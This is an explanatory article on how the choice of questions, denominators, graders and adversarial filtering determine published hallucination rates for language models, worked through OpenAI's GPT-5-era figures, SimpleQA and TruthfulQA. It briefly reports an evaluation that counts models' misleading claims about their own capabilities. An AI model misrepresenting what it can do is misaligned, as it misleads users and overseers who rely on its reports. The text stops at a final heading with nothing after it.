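# How the choice of questions determines a measured hallucination rate

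## Why a hallucination rate has no meaning without its questions

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently whether or not what they write is true. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, such as a wrong birthday, an invented court case or a misreported dosage. To measure a model's hallucination rate, an evaluator asks it a set of questions, grades the answers and divides the number of answers that contain hallucinations by some total.

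A hallucination rate depends at least as much on the questions as on the model, though people tend to quote it as a property of the model. The same model can hallucinate at a rate under 5% on one set of questions and 40% on another, with no mistake in the grading.

### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers have never settled on one definition of hallucination. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) describes how loosely the field uses the word and argues for a strict sense that counts only confident errors. In that sense, a model that replies "I don't know" is abstaining, not hallucinating, and "I'm not sure, but maybe 1912" doesn't count even if the date is wrong, because it warns the reader to check. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) similarly defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models" and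 also separates abstentions from errors.

A second disagreement is about what a statement must conflict with to count as a hallucination. *HalluLens* (2025), which introduces a hallucination test, separates intrinsic hallucinations, which conflict with the text the user supplied, from extrinsic ones, which conflict with the model's training data. Under that definition, an answer that was correct when the developers collected the data but has since become false is outdated, not a hallucination. The distinction matters little to someone who wants to know how often users receive false information, since a user who asks who the prime minister is gets the wrong name either way. The broader definition, a false or unsupported statement presented as fact, suits that purpose better.

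### The rate as a weighted average

Let h(x) be the chance that a model gives a hallucinated answer to a prompt x. It is a chance because the model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates, so h(x) for that prompt is presumably close to 1. For "What is the capital of France?" it is close to 0.

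Now let P be the prompt distribution: the set of prompts a test draws on, with the probability P(x) of drawing each. The hallucination rate is the expected value of h over P:

R(P) = Σₓ P(x) · h(x)

The hallucination rate is the average chance of a hallucinated answer, with each prompt weighted by how often it comes up. The function h describes the model, and P describes the evaluator's choice of questions. Two evaluators can agree about h(x) for every prompt and still publish different rates if they choose different questions, which is how OpenAI could report several for GPT-5.

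Access to search also changes h(x). In a closed-book test, the model answers from memory, without search or documents. With search, it can look up a fact it never learned, but it can also misread the page it finds. A closed-book rate is therefore weak evidence of how often a product will hallucinate if it searches the web before answering.

A benchmark, meaning a fixed test with a published score, has a prompt distribution even if its makers never thought about one. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that each question in a test of n questions has a weight of 1/n. Every prompt outside the test has a weight of zero. The average over those n questions would match the rate in real use if the questions were a random sample of what people ask, but Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Examining the robustness of LLM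 evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that they generally are not. There is also no single real-world distribution to sample from, because prompts vary with the use, as between a law firm and a homework app.

Production traffic consists of the prompts that real users send to a deployed product. If P is production traffic, with each prompt counted as often as it occurs, R(P) is the typical-user rate.

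If a model handles most everyday prompts without error, a random sample of them turns up few failures for the money spent on grading, so test makers have good reason to choose questions in other ways. Some use adversarial selection, which keeps candidate questions that a model answered wrongly. Others start from flagged prompts, which come from conversations in which users reported a factual error. Some ask about the long tail, the many subjects that people each rarely write or ask about, such as the career of a minor provincial architect. A false-premise question takes something untrue for granted, such as "When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?", when he won only one. A nonexistent-entity question asks about a person, work, product or software package that does not exist.

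Choices like these usually give more weight to prompts with a high h(x). An elicited rate is a rate over prompts that somebody chose, wrote or optimised to make a model fail. Contamination can instead lower the measured rate. If the test questions or their answers are in the model's training data, the model may reproduce them and look more reliable than it would on new questions of the same kind. One defence is a refreshed question set, whose makers regenerate or replace the questions on a schedule or at each run.

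Nobody can list every prompt, so in practice evaluators work with strata. A stratum is a group of prompts of one kind, such as medical questions, with its own error rate. If stratum k makes up a share wₖ of the prompts and the model hallucinates on a share rₖ of that stratum, the sum becomes

R(P) = Σₖ wₖ · rₖ

This is the same quantity with the terms grouped. The grouping also suggests a way to get from one rate to another, called reweighting, which keeps the rₖ and averages them again with the weights of a different prompt distribution. But each rₖ is itself an average over the prompts in its stratum, and a test and a product may have quite different mixes of prompts in the same stratum. "Medical questions", for example, can be about the usual dose of ibuprofen or the interactions of a drug for a rare disease.

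### A ranking that reverses

Suppose 95% of a chatbot's traffic is common prompts and 5% is hard ones, while half the prompts in an evaluator's test are hard. Two models have the following rates.

| | Common prompts | Hard prompts | Traffic (5% hard) | Test (50% hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 40% | 2.95% | 20.5% |
| Model B | 3% | 20% | 3.85% | 11.5% |

On traffic, model A's rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95% and model B's is 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 20% = 3.85%, so A is the better model for these users. On the test, A's rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 40% = 20.5% and B's is 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 20% = 11.5%, which makes A look almost twice as bad as B.

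The ranking reverses only because traffic and the test weight hard and common prompts differently. B's hallucination rate is 20 points lower than A's on hard prompts and 2 points higher on common ones. In traffic, one prompt in twenty is hard, so the first difference lowers B's overall rate relative to A's by 1 point and the second raises it by 1.9. On the test, where half the prompts are hard, the same differences lower it by 10 points and raise it by 1. The models tie at roughly 4.5% when hard prompts make up one eleventh of the total, about 9%. A has the lower rate below that share, and B has the lower rate above it.

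Sun and colleagues prove a condition under which an evaluator can rule out a reversal. They place questions on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and measure how far, on average, the weight in the test would have to move along the scale to match the distribution of interest (the 1-Wasserstein distance). They multiply this distance by a bound on how steeply the gap between the two models can change with difficulty. If the models' gap under the distribution of interest is larger than the product, the test must rank them the same way.

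If common prompts are placed at 0 and hard ones at 1, the gap between A's rate and B's rises from −2 points to +20, a slope of 22 points. The test shifts 45% of the weight from common prompts to hard ones. The product, 0.45 × 22 = 9.9 points, far exceeds the 0.9 points that separate the models on traffic, so the condition fails. Here the gap moves by the full 9.9 points, from 0.9 in A's favour on traffic to 9 in B's on the test.

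Adding more questions of the same kind does not fix this. With 1,000 questions, A's 20.5% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points. With 100,000, the margin shrinks to a quarter of a point, and the traffic rate of 2.95% is still far outside it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of such tests, treats the questions as a draw from an unseen "super-population", and its error bars apply to that population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Both papers are useful, but if half of a test's prompts are hard, half of the prompts in the universe of similar questions are hard too, and an interval around the score does not measure how far that universe is from traffic.

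### Three purposes, three kinds of question set

An evaluator who wants to know how often users encounter errors needs the typical-user rate. Measuring it requires prompts sampled from production traffic, or at least strata weighted by their share of traffic. In the example, the typical-user rate is 2.95% for A and 3.85% for B. The test result of 20.5% does not estimate this rate.

When an evaluator wants to know which of two models has the lower hallucination rate, the absolute rates matter less, and a hard test can be more efficient because it separates models that look alike on easy prompts. The answer still holds only for a stated mix of prompts, unless one model has the lower rate in every category of prompt.

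Even a fair comparison on user traffic is complicated by how users react to the answers they get. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, distinguishes comparing two models on the same prompt distribution from comparing each model on the prompts its own users go on to send. In Li's worked example, both models write usable drafts for 90% of routine emails. One of them writes more excellent drafts, so its users then trust it with difficult emails, where any model fails more often. Over two rounds, 81.1% of that model's drafts are usable, against 86.7% of the other's, although it does at least as well on routine emails and much better on difficult ones. Li measures usable drafts, but the same arithmetic applies to hallucinations, so a model that earns more trust may receive harder questions and show a higher hallucination rate as a result.

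The remaining purpose is to learn how badly a model does on its worst inputs. A developer looking for failures before release wants to know how high h(x) can go and which prompts make it that high. This doesn't depend on how often users send those prompts, so P(x) is irrelevant. Model B is safer by this measure, with a rate of 20% on hard prompts against A's 40%. Multiplying an elicited rate by the number of daily users does not give a count of daily errors.

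Much confusion over published rates comes from using a figure suited to one of these purposes for another. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) offers a template that helps prevent this: "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]". Headlines usually give the amount and the concept but leave out the population. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) states that if the population is unspecified, no one can expect the measurement to generalise beyond the data in hand.

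### What to divide by

The same graded answers also yield different rates depending on the denominator. For example, models C and D each receive the same 100 questions. Model C answers 80 and abstains on 20. Of its answers, 60 have no errors and 20 contain at least one false claim. Model D answers 44 and abstains on 56. Of its answers, 30 have no errors and 14 contain at least one false claim. Every answer makes five factual claims, so C makes 400 claims, of which 24 are false, and D makes 220, of which 22 are false.

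| Denominator | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 24/400 = 6% | 22/220 = 10% |
| Responses, abstentions included | 20/100 = 20% | 14/100 = 14% |
| Questions attempted | 20/80 = 25% | 14/44 = 32% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 20/40 = 50% | 14/70 = 20% |

So C's rate is anything from 6% to 50%, and C is better than D on two rows and worse on the other two.

The top row gives the claim-level rate, the share of factual claims in the answers that are wrong, which suits long answers. *FactCorrector* (2026), which presents a method for correcting such answers, splits them into "atoms", or single claims, and counts the atoms that the available evidence supports separately from those it contradicts. An evaluator has to decide how to treat atoms that fall in neither group, since a claim that no source confirms may be invented or merely obscure.

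The response-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one error of a stated severity. Kalai and colleagues, for example, count a response as an error if it contains one or more plausible falsehoods. If each claim has an independent 1% chance of being false, an answer with 20 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one false claim. Prompts that ask for long answers will therefore raise the response-level rate even if the model is no less accurate on each claim.

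For short questions with one right answer, the choice is mostly whether to count questions the model abstains on. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) defines "hallucination rate" as wrong answers over all questions, and reports wrong answers over attempted questions separately. The first rate is the second multiplied by the share of questions the model attempts, which for C gives 80% × 25% = 20%. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), a test of short factual questions in Chinese, instead reports the share of attempted questions answered correctly, called "correct given attempted", which would be 75% for C. A model can lower its rate over all questions by abstaining more, even if a larger share of the answers it gives are wrong, as happens with D.

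The bottom row is the easiest to misread. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a closed-book test from the firm Artificial Analysis, defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by all questions the model did not get fully right, including partly correct answers and abstentions. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare assistants, similarly measures the share of incorrect responses that came without a refusal. These rates are useful for describing what a model does when it lacks the answer, but they do not give the chance that an answer is false. A model that answers 99 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the last one has a rate of 1% over all questions and 100% by the *AA-Omniscience* definition.

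## One model, several rates: OpenAI's figures from GPT-5 onward

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a system card, a document describing how a developer tested a new model. GPT-5 combines a fast model with a slower reasoning model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking and compares it with its predecessor, o3. A reader could quote a rate of 4.5%, 4.8%, 9%, 40% or 47% for gpt-5-thinking, depending on which line of the card they used.

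| Prompts | Search | What the rate counts | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resembling ChatGPT traffic | on | claims with any error | 4.5% | 12.7% | 65% |
| Resembling ChatGPT traffic | on | responses with a major error | 4.8% | 22.0% | 78% |
| LongFact and FActScore | on, then off | false claims | under a fifth of o3's rate | – | over 80% |
| SimpleQA | off | questions answered wrongly | 40% | 46% | 13% |
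| AbstentionBench | not stated | unanswerable questions answered anyway | 47% | 56% | 16% |
| Chart questions, images removed | not stated | responses that hide the missing image | 9% | 87% | 90% |

The rates in the first two rows come closest to what a typical user would see. OpenAI describes the prompts as representative of real ChatGPT conversations, but doesn't say how many there were or how it selected them. LongFact's questions, which a language model wrote, ask for detailed answers about a particular object or a broad concept. FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. SimpleQA has short questions with one right answer, which OpenAI kept because a model had failed them.

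AbstentionBench tests whether a model abstains when a question is vague, ill-posed or impossible to answer. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, so it failed to abstain on 47%. The 47% isn't quite a hallucination rate, because an answer to a vague question may contain nothing false. For the last row, OpenAI removed the charts from questions about charts, so a model that answers as if it had seen one is making something up.

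The reductions in the last column vary as much as the rates. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking had 90% fewer failures on missing images and 13% fewer errors on SimpleQA. One likely reason is that OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on requests with important content removed, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. The missing-image test closely resembles that training. SimpleQA without search depends mostly on what a model has memorised, and the two models answered nearly the same share of its questions correctly (55% and 54%).

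### Where the gaps come from

OpenAI used different prompts, search settings, denominators and grading methods to measure the 4.5% and 40% rates. Nobody can determine how much each change contributed to the 35.5-point difference, but the published figures allow some partial comparisons.

On ChatGPT-like prompts, the measured rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated per claim or per response. OpenAI counted 7.2 correct claims per response from gpt-5-thinking. With 4.5% of claims wrong, a response has about 7.5 claims, of which 0.34 are wrong on average. If each of those errors fell in a different response, 34% of responses would contain one. Only 4.8% contain a major error, so most of the errors must be minor or concentrated in a few responses. The 4.5% and 4.8% figures are close by coincidence; for o3, the same two measures are 12.7% and 22.0%.

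OpenAI evidently calculates the SimpleQA hallucination rate over all questions, since no model's shares of right and wrong answers add up to more than 100%. For gpt-5-thinking they add up to 95%, so it abstained on about 5%. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the remaining 52%. Its hallucination rate is therefore much lower than gpt-5-thinking's (26% against 40%), although it was wrong on a larger share of the questions it attempted (54% against 42%).

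The effect of search is clearer in results from December 2025, when OpenAI retested GPT-5 for the release of GPT-5.2. Aigazine, a news site, reports that 7.3% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses had a major error when the model could browse. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) cites a figure of 16.8% from Mashable, apparently for the same model without browsing. If both figures are shares of responses, search cut the rate by just over half.

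The prompts seem to account for much of the remaining difference. With search off, the rate is about 17% on ChatGPT-like prompts and 40% on SimpleQA, even though a chat response makes several claims that could be wrong and a SimpleQA answer makes only one. The comparison is rough because the 17% probably leaves out minor errors and comes from a later round of testing. Still, it suggests that SimpleQA's questions are much harder for the model than the ones people usually ask.

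### How far to trust the grader

For the ChatGPT-like prompts, OpenAI used a language model with web access to extract the factual claims from each response and check them. People independently assessed claims the grader had extracted, and OpenAI reports that they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify real errors the people had missed, which it took as a reason for confidence in the grader.

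The grader and people disagreed on 25% of claims, which is a lot when the rate to be measured is 4.5%. In a random sample of gpt-5-thinking's claims, the grader would have marked only about 4.5% as false, so most disagreements would be over claims that people called false and the grader called true. OpenAI describes the opposite pattern, with the grader calling claims false that people called true. The sample therefore probably contained a higher share of claims that the grader had marked as false than a random sample would, in which case the 75% agreement doesn't measure the grader's accuracy on ordinary claims. The check also can't reveal errors in claims that the grader failed to extract.

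A grader's false alarms matter more when real errors are rare. Suppose 2% of a model's claims are false, and the grader catches 90% of those but also marks 3% of true claims as false. The measured error rate would be 0.9 × 2% + 0.03 × 98% = 4.7%, more than twice the true rate. For an older model with 10% false claims, the same grader would report 11.7%. The older model's error rate would then appear to be about two and a half times the newer model's, when it is actually five times as high.

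### GPT-5's second set of scores

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the card for GPT-5.2, again uses prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations and again reports errors as a share of claims and as a share of responses. Aigazine reports that GPT-5 Thinking this time made errors in 1.1% of claims and major errors in 7.3% of responses. The corresponding figures are 1.5% and 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, and 0.8% and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Aigazine is a secondary source, but its figures fit OpenAI's launch announcement, which reported 30% fewer responses with errors than for GPT-5.1; the fall from 8.8% to 5.8% is a 34% reduction.

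Within four months, GPT-5's rate per claim fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, while its rate per response rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI gives no specific reason. The card has a general note that scores for earlier models come from their latest versions and "may vary slightly from values published at launch". But the fourfold change in the rate per claim is more than slight, and a model update is unlikely to move the two rates in opposite directions unless the answers also became much longer.

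In August, responses averaged 0.34 wrong claims, and 4.8% of responses had major errors. At that ratio, a major-error rate of 7.3% would mean about 0.52 wrong claims per response. If only 1.1% of claims are wrong, the average response would then have to contain about 47 claims, up from 7.5 in August. Either the answers became far longer, the grader split them into smaller claims, or it stopped counting most minor errors. A new sample of prompts may also have contributed. In the announcement, OpenAI says that claim-level rates are far lower than response-level rates because most responses contain many claims, but gpt-5-thinking's two rates were close in August.

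In the December measurement, which covered both models, false claims fell from 1.1% with GPT-5 to 0.8% with GPT-5.2. Comparing the models' launch figures would give a much larger drop, from 4.5% to 0.8%.

OpenAI also broke the results down by subject. With browsing, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five domains: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. OpenAI does not publish each domain's share of traffic.

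On the missing-image test, GPT-5.2 Thinking initially looked worse than its predecessors. OpenAI traced part of the problem to the prompts, some of which had strict output rules such as "Only output an integer". A model that follows such a rule cannot report that the image is missing. A few words in the prompt can therefore raise the measured hallucination rate without any change in the model's knowledge.

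### Testing on prompts that users flagged

By April 2026 OpenAI had changed the prompts in the hallucination sections of its system cards. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) report on flagged prompts. *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), which announced a new default model for ChatGPT, adds high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, reports on flagged prompts, high-stakes prompts and a "factuality-heavy" set, which resembles the ChatGPT conversations that depend most on facts.

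| Model | Prompts | Compared with | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | flagged | GPT-5.4 | claims 23% more likely to be correct, responses with an error 3% less frequent |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | high-stakes | GPT-5.3 Instant | 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | flagged | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | flagged | GPT-5.5 | slightly fewer errors, far fewer repeats of the flagged error |
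| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | all three sets | GPT-5.5 Instant | error rates down by roughly 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | all three sets | GPT-5.5 Instant | down by over 60% on high-stakes prompts, roughly 30% on the others |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | flagged | GPT-5.6 Sol | substantially fewer errors, far fewer repeats of the flagged error |

In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts "should not be interpreted as hallucination rates observed in production" and expects them to be much higher than the true rates. It estimates rates in real use separately, by re-running past conversations with a new model before release.

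Flagged prompts have the advantage of producing many errors per graded answer, so an evaluator needs fewer answers to detect an improvement. Suppose a new model cuts errors by 37.3%. If the old rate was 4%, the new rate is 2.5%, and an evaluator needs about 2,200 responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the old rate was 40%, the new rate is 25%, and about 150 responses from each model are enough. A flagged set also works as a regression test, since it shows whether a new model still makes mistakes that users have reported.

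But readers can't tell from the 37.3% alone which of those cases applies, and OpenAI published no absolute rates in the announcement. It's also unclear whether "fewer hallucinated claims" means a smaller share of claims or a smaller number. OpenAI advertised GPT-5.5 Instant's answers as tighter and more to the point, and a model that makes 30% fewer claims at the same error rate makes 30% fewer false ones.

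OpenAI explains that GPT-5.5, by contrast, makes more claims per response than GPT-5.4, so its responses contain errors nearly as often although each claim is more reliable. If the error rate per claim fell by 23% and the number of claims rose by 30%, the number of false claims per response would stay about the same (0.77 × 1.3 ≈ 1). OpenAI's wording, that claims are "23% more likely to be factually correct", literally means that the share of correct claims rose by 23%. That would be possible only if no more than about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, since 81% × 1.23 ≈ 100%.

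Choosing prompts because users flagged an older model's answers also favours the newer model. In a simplified case, an old and a new model each fail on 5% of user prompts, their failures are unrelated, and each always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If an evaluator tests both on prompts that users flagged after the old model failed, the old model fails on all of them and the new one on 5%, a reduction of 95%, although users would meet just as many errors with either. Real models vary their answers and share many weaknesses, so the effect should be smaller, but it doesn't disappear. It's largest when the comparison model is the one whose answers users flagged, and OpenAI says only that the flags came from users of its prior models.

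For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI measured both whether a response contained any error and whether it repeated the particular error a user had flagged. The model repeated flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors overall. This somewhat resembles a selection effect, but a model that had improved only on the flagged errors would show the same pattern, so the results don't settle how much of the gain comes from selection.

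Users can also flag only the mistakes they notice. A person will spot a wrong street name in their own town but may miss an invented citation in an unfamiliar field. Flagged prompts therefore under-represent the errors most likely to mislead people.

Even a real improvement on flagged prompts may change little for the average user. Suppose prompts of this kind make up 2% of traffic and produce errors 50% of the time, while all other prompts produce errors 3% of the time. The overall error rate is then 3.9%. Reducing errors on the first group by 37.3% lowers the overall rate to 3.6%, but an increase from 3% to 3.4% on the other prompts would cancel the gain.

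GPT-5.2 Thinking's rates below 1% in finance and law came from prompts that resemble ordinary traffic. For the August update, OpenAI selected difficult, high-stakes medical, legal and financial prompts, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

### The 86% on AA-Omniscience

GPT-5.5 also has a hallucination rate of 86% on AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test from Artificial Analysis. Jackson and colleagues derived the test's 6,000 questions from authoritative academic and industry sources. The questions cover 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. Specialist questions answered without search would produce more errors than ChatGPT traffic, however hallucination is defined.

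GPT-5.5's 86% rate is high mainly because the denominator leaves out the questions it got right. It answered 57% of the questions correctly, so the denominator is the other 43%. It answered 86% of those wrongly, or about 37% of all questions, and abstained on most of the remaining 6%. Of the questions it attempted, it got about 39% wrong.

The same formula turns gpt-5-thinking's 40% on SimpleQA into 89%, because out of every 100 questions, it failed to get 45 right and answered 40 of those incorrectly. The result is 100% for o3, which almost never abstained, and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Most of the gap between GPT-5.5's 86% and GPT-5's published 40% arises because the first figure is a share of the questions the model didn't get right and the second is a share of all questions, so the two figures don't show that the newer model hallucinates twice as often.

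The 86% rate shows that GPT-5.5 rarely abstains when it doesn't know an answer, but this rate can stay high while a model improves. If a later model got 80% of the questions right and 17% wrong and abstained on 3%, its rate would be 85%, almost the same as GPT-5.5's, with fewer than half as many wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues also publish an index that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and counts abstentions as zero. GPT-5.5 would score about 20 on this index, and the later model would score 63.

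### The 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra has a rate of 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. Astra's figure probably doesn't measure the same thing as GPT-5's launch figure of 4.5% of claims, so their closeness may not mean that OpenAI made hardly any progress in a year.

OpenAI lists the benchmark under alignment, beside tests of whether a model oversteps its limits. Elsewhere in the post, it describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation", which counts a model's misleading claims about its own capabilities, and says that Astra is three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent what it can do. The benchmark's rates of 12.2% and 4.2% give a similar ratio, 2.9, so the 4.2% seems to cover statements such as a false claim to have access to a tool, not mistakes about history or medicine.

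The figure also changed after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post for Fortune. Astra's rate fell from 4.2% to 2% within hours and later returned to 4.2%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 12.2% to 9.4% and also returned. With the lower figures, Sol's rate was nearly five times Astra's, up from about three times. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. Noise of that size can be as large as Astra's 4.2% rate.

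Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained to Forlini that the Astra card has "barely any details about the evaluation" and doesn't give the number of test items. Readers need that number to judge whether a drop from 4.2% to 2% could be chance, because the 95% margin of error on a rate of 4.2% is about 1.8 points with 500 items and about 0.6 with 5,000.

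## TruthfulQA and SimpleQA: questions kept because a model failed them

OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of SimpleQA's questions wrongly without search, but SimpleQA includes only questions that an earlier OpenAI model had answered wrongly at least once. How much this adversarial selection raises the measured rate depends on the selection rule and on which model's errors it uses. TruthfulQA, an older test, helps show the effect because only about half of its questions were selected this way.

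### TruthfulQA's filtered and unfiltered questions

Models learn by predicting text that people wrote, so they also learn popular mistakes. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls the resulting false answers "imitative falsehoods" and presents a test designed to provoke them. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The test has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and conspiracies.

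TruthfulQA contains two batches of questions. For the first, the researchers wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, put each one to the largest GPT-3 model several times, and dropped those it consistently answered correctly. That left 437 "filtered" questions. They then wrote another 380 "unfiltered" questions without testing them on the model. These aren't a neutral sample either, because the researchers wrote them to be difficult and by then had a good idea of what GPT-3 got wrong.

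An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" passes. Lin and colleagues give each model's average truth score over all 817 questions and over the unfiltered ones, from which the score on the filtered questions can be worked out by subtraction. In the table, 175B stands for 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

| Model | Filtered | Unfiltered | Difference |
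|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, standard prompt (the filter) | 14% | 28% | 14 points |
| GPT-3 175B, "helpful" prompt | 58% | 60% | 2 points |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 22% | 26% | 4 points |
| GPT-J 6B | 24% | 29% | 5 points |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 29% | 30% | 1 point |

The filtered questions are harder in every row, but the gap for GPT-3 with the prompt used for filtering is about three times the gap for GPT-J, a similar model trained on different data. The same GPT-3 scores only 2 points lower on the filtered questions when given the "helpful" prompt, which told it to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The filtering therefore selected mainly against one combination of model and prompt, although the gap may be smaller with the helpful prompt partly because the model abstained much more often.

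The filter also reversed the ranking of two GPT-3 models. The largest was slightly more truthful than the 6.7B version on the unfiltered questions (28% against 26%) but less truthful on the full test (21% against 24%). TruthfulQA is best known for finding that larger models were less truthful, and for this pair that finding depends on the filter. But the broader trend also appears on the unfiltered questions alone, where truthfulness falls from 38% for the smallest GPT-3 to 28% for the largest, and from 38% to 29% in the GPT-J family, which Lin and colleagues never used to filter questions.

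A filter can also select oddly worded questions, which a model might fail for reasons unrelated to any misconception. To check this, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. GPT-3 wrongly answered that fortune cookies originated in China, but it correctly answered the United States when the question was changed to ask about chocolate chip cookies. The largest models did well on the edited questions, so wording alone doesn't explain most of their failures on the originals.

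The highest model score in TruthfulQA's main experiments was 58%, against 94% for a person with internet access. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) lists TruthfulQA among the tests that modern models have saturated, meaning that scores are now too high to tell the best models apart. Lin and colleagues warned that their questions didn't come from a deployed system, so the scores may over- or underestimate truthfulness in real use.

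### How OpenAI collected SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI collected them. An annotator wrote a question with a single answer that wouldn't change over time, and linked to a page that supported the answer. The annotator then marked answers from four OpenAI models as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If none was incorrect, the annotator had to write a new question.

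One wrong answer in four was enough for SimpleQA to keep a question, and an abstention didn't count as wrong. For most of the collection period, all four answers came from GPT-4 models with different release dates. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one of these models with the weaker GPT-3.5, so slightly easier questions qualified.

A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first annotator's answer, and OpenAI kept a question only if the two agreed and had found sources on at least two websites. A third annotator then answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions. After inspecting the disagreements, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty, for instance because they were ambiguous or reputable sources contradicted each other.

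In the first results, from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly and 61% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 29% correctly and 36% wrongly, and abstained on 35%. Wei and colleagues use Claude's low score to check that the test wasn't hard only for OpenAI's models. The score shows that the questions are hard in general, but not that the selection treated both companies' models equally. Of the questions each model attempted, GPT-4o got 61% wrong and Claude 56%. That gap could come from the selection, or from Claude abstaining when it was likely to be wrong.

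### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of answering an easy question wrongly on each attempt, and a 60% chance for a hard one. If 80% of the questions in a candidate pool are easy and 20% are hard, the model's hallucination rate on the pool is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 60% = 13.6%.

The evaluator now keeps only the questions that the model fails at least once in four attempts. If the attempts are independent, the probability of being kept is 1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8% for an easy question and 1 − 0.4⁴ = 97.4% for a hard one. The evaluator therefore keeps 0.8 × 7.8% + 0.2 × 97.4% = 25.7% of the pool, and about 76% of the questions kept are hard. When the same model answers them again, its rate is 0.76 × 60% + 0.24 × 2% ≈ 46%, which is 3.4 times its rate on the full pool.

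| Rule for keeping a question | Share of pool kept | Share of hard questions | Rate on a new attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep everything | 100% | 20% | 13.6% |
| wrong at least once in four attempts | 25.7% | 76% | 46% |
| wrong on a single attempt | 13.6% | 88% | 53% |
| wrong on all four attempts | 2.6% | almost 100% | 60% |

An easy question is more likely to be kept if it is asked four times and any wrong answer counts than if it is asked once, because there are four chances for an unlucky mistake. SimpleQA used this kind of rule, although its four answers came from different models.

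The calculation assumes that all hard questions are equally hard. Suppose instead that the model always fails 60% of the hard questions and 2% of the easy ones, and never fails the others. The pool's rate is still 13.6%, but the evaluator now keeps only questions that the model always fails, so the measured rate is 100%. The same pool rate and rule can therefore produce a measured rate of 46% or 100%, depending on how consistently the model answers.

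Dividing the score by a fixed factor wouldn't undo the effect of the four-attempt rule, either. If only 2% of the pool were hard questions, each with a 60% chance of failure, the rule would raise the rate from 3.2% to 13.8%, a factor of 4.4 instead of 3.4. Working back from a SimpleQA score to the rate on the annotators' original pool would require the discarded questions as well. Even that pool wouldn't resemble user traffic, because the annotators knew they had to write questions that a model would fail.

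### Why the filter model does worst

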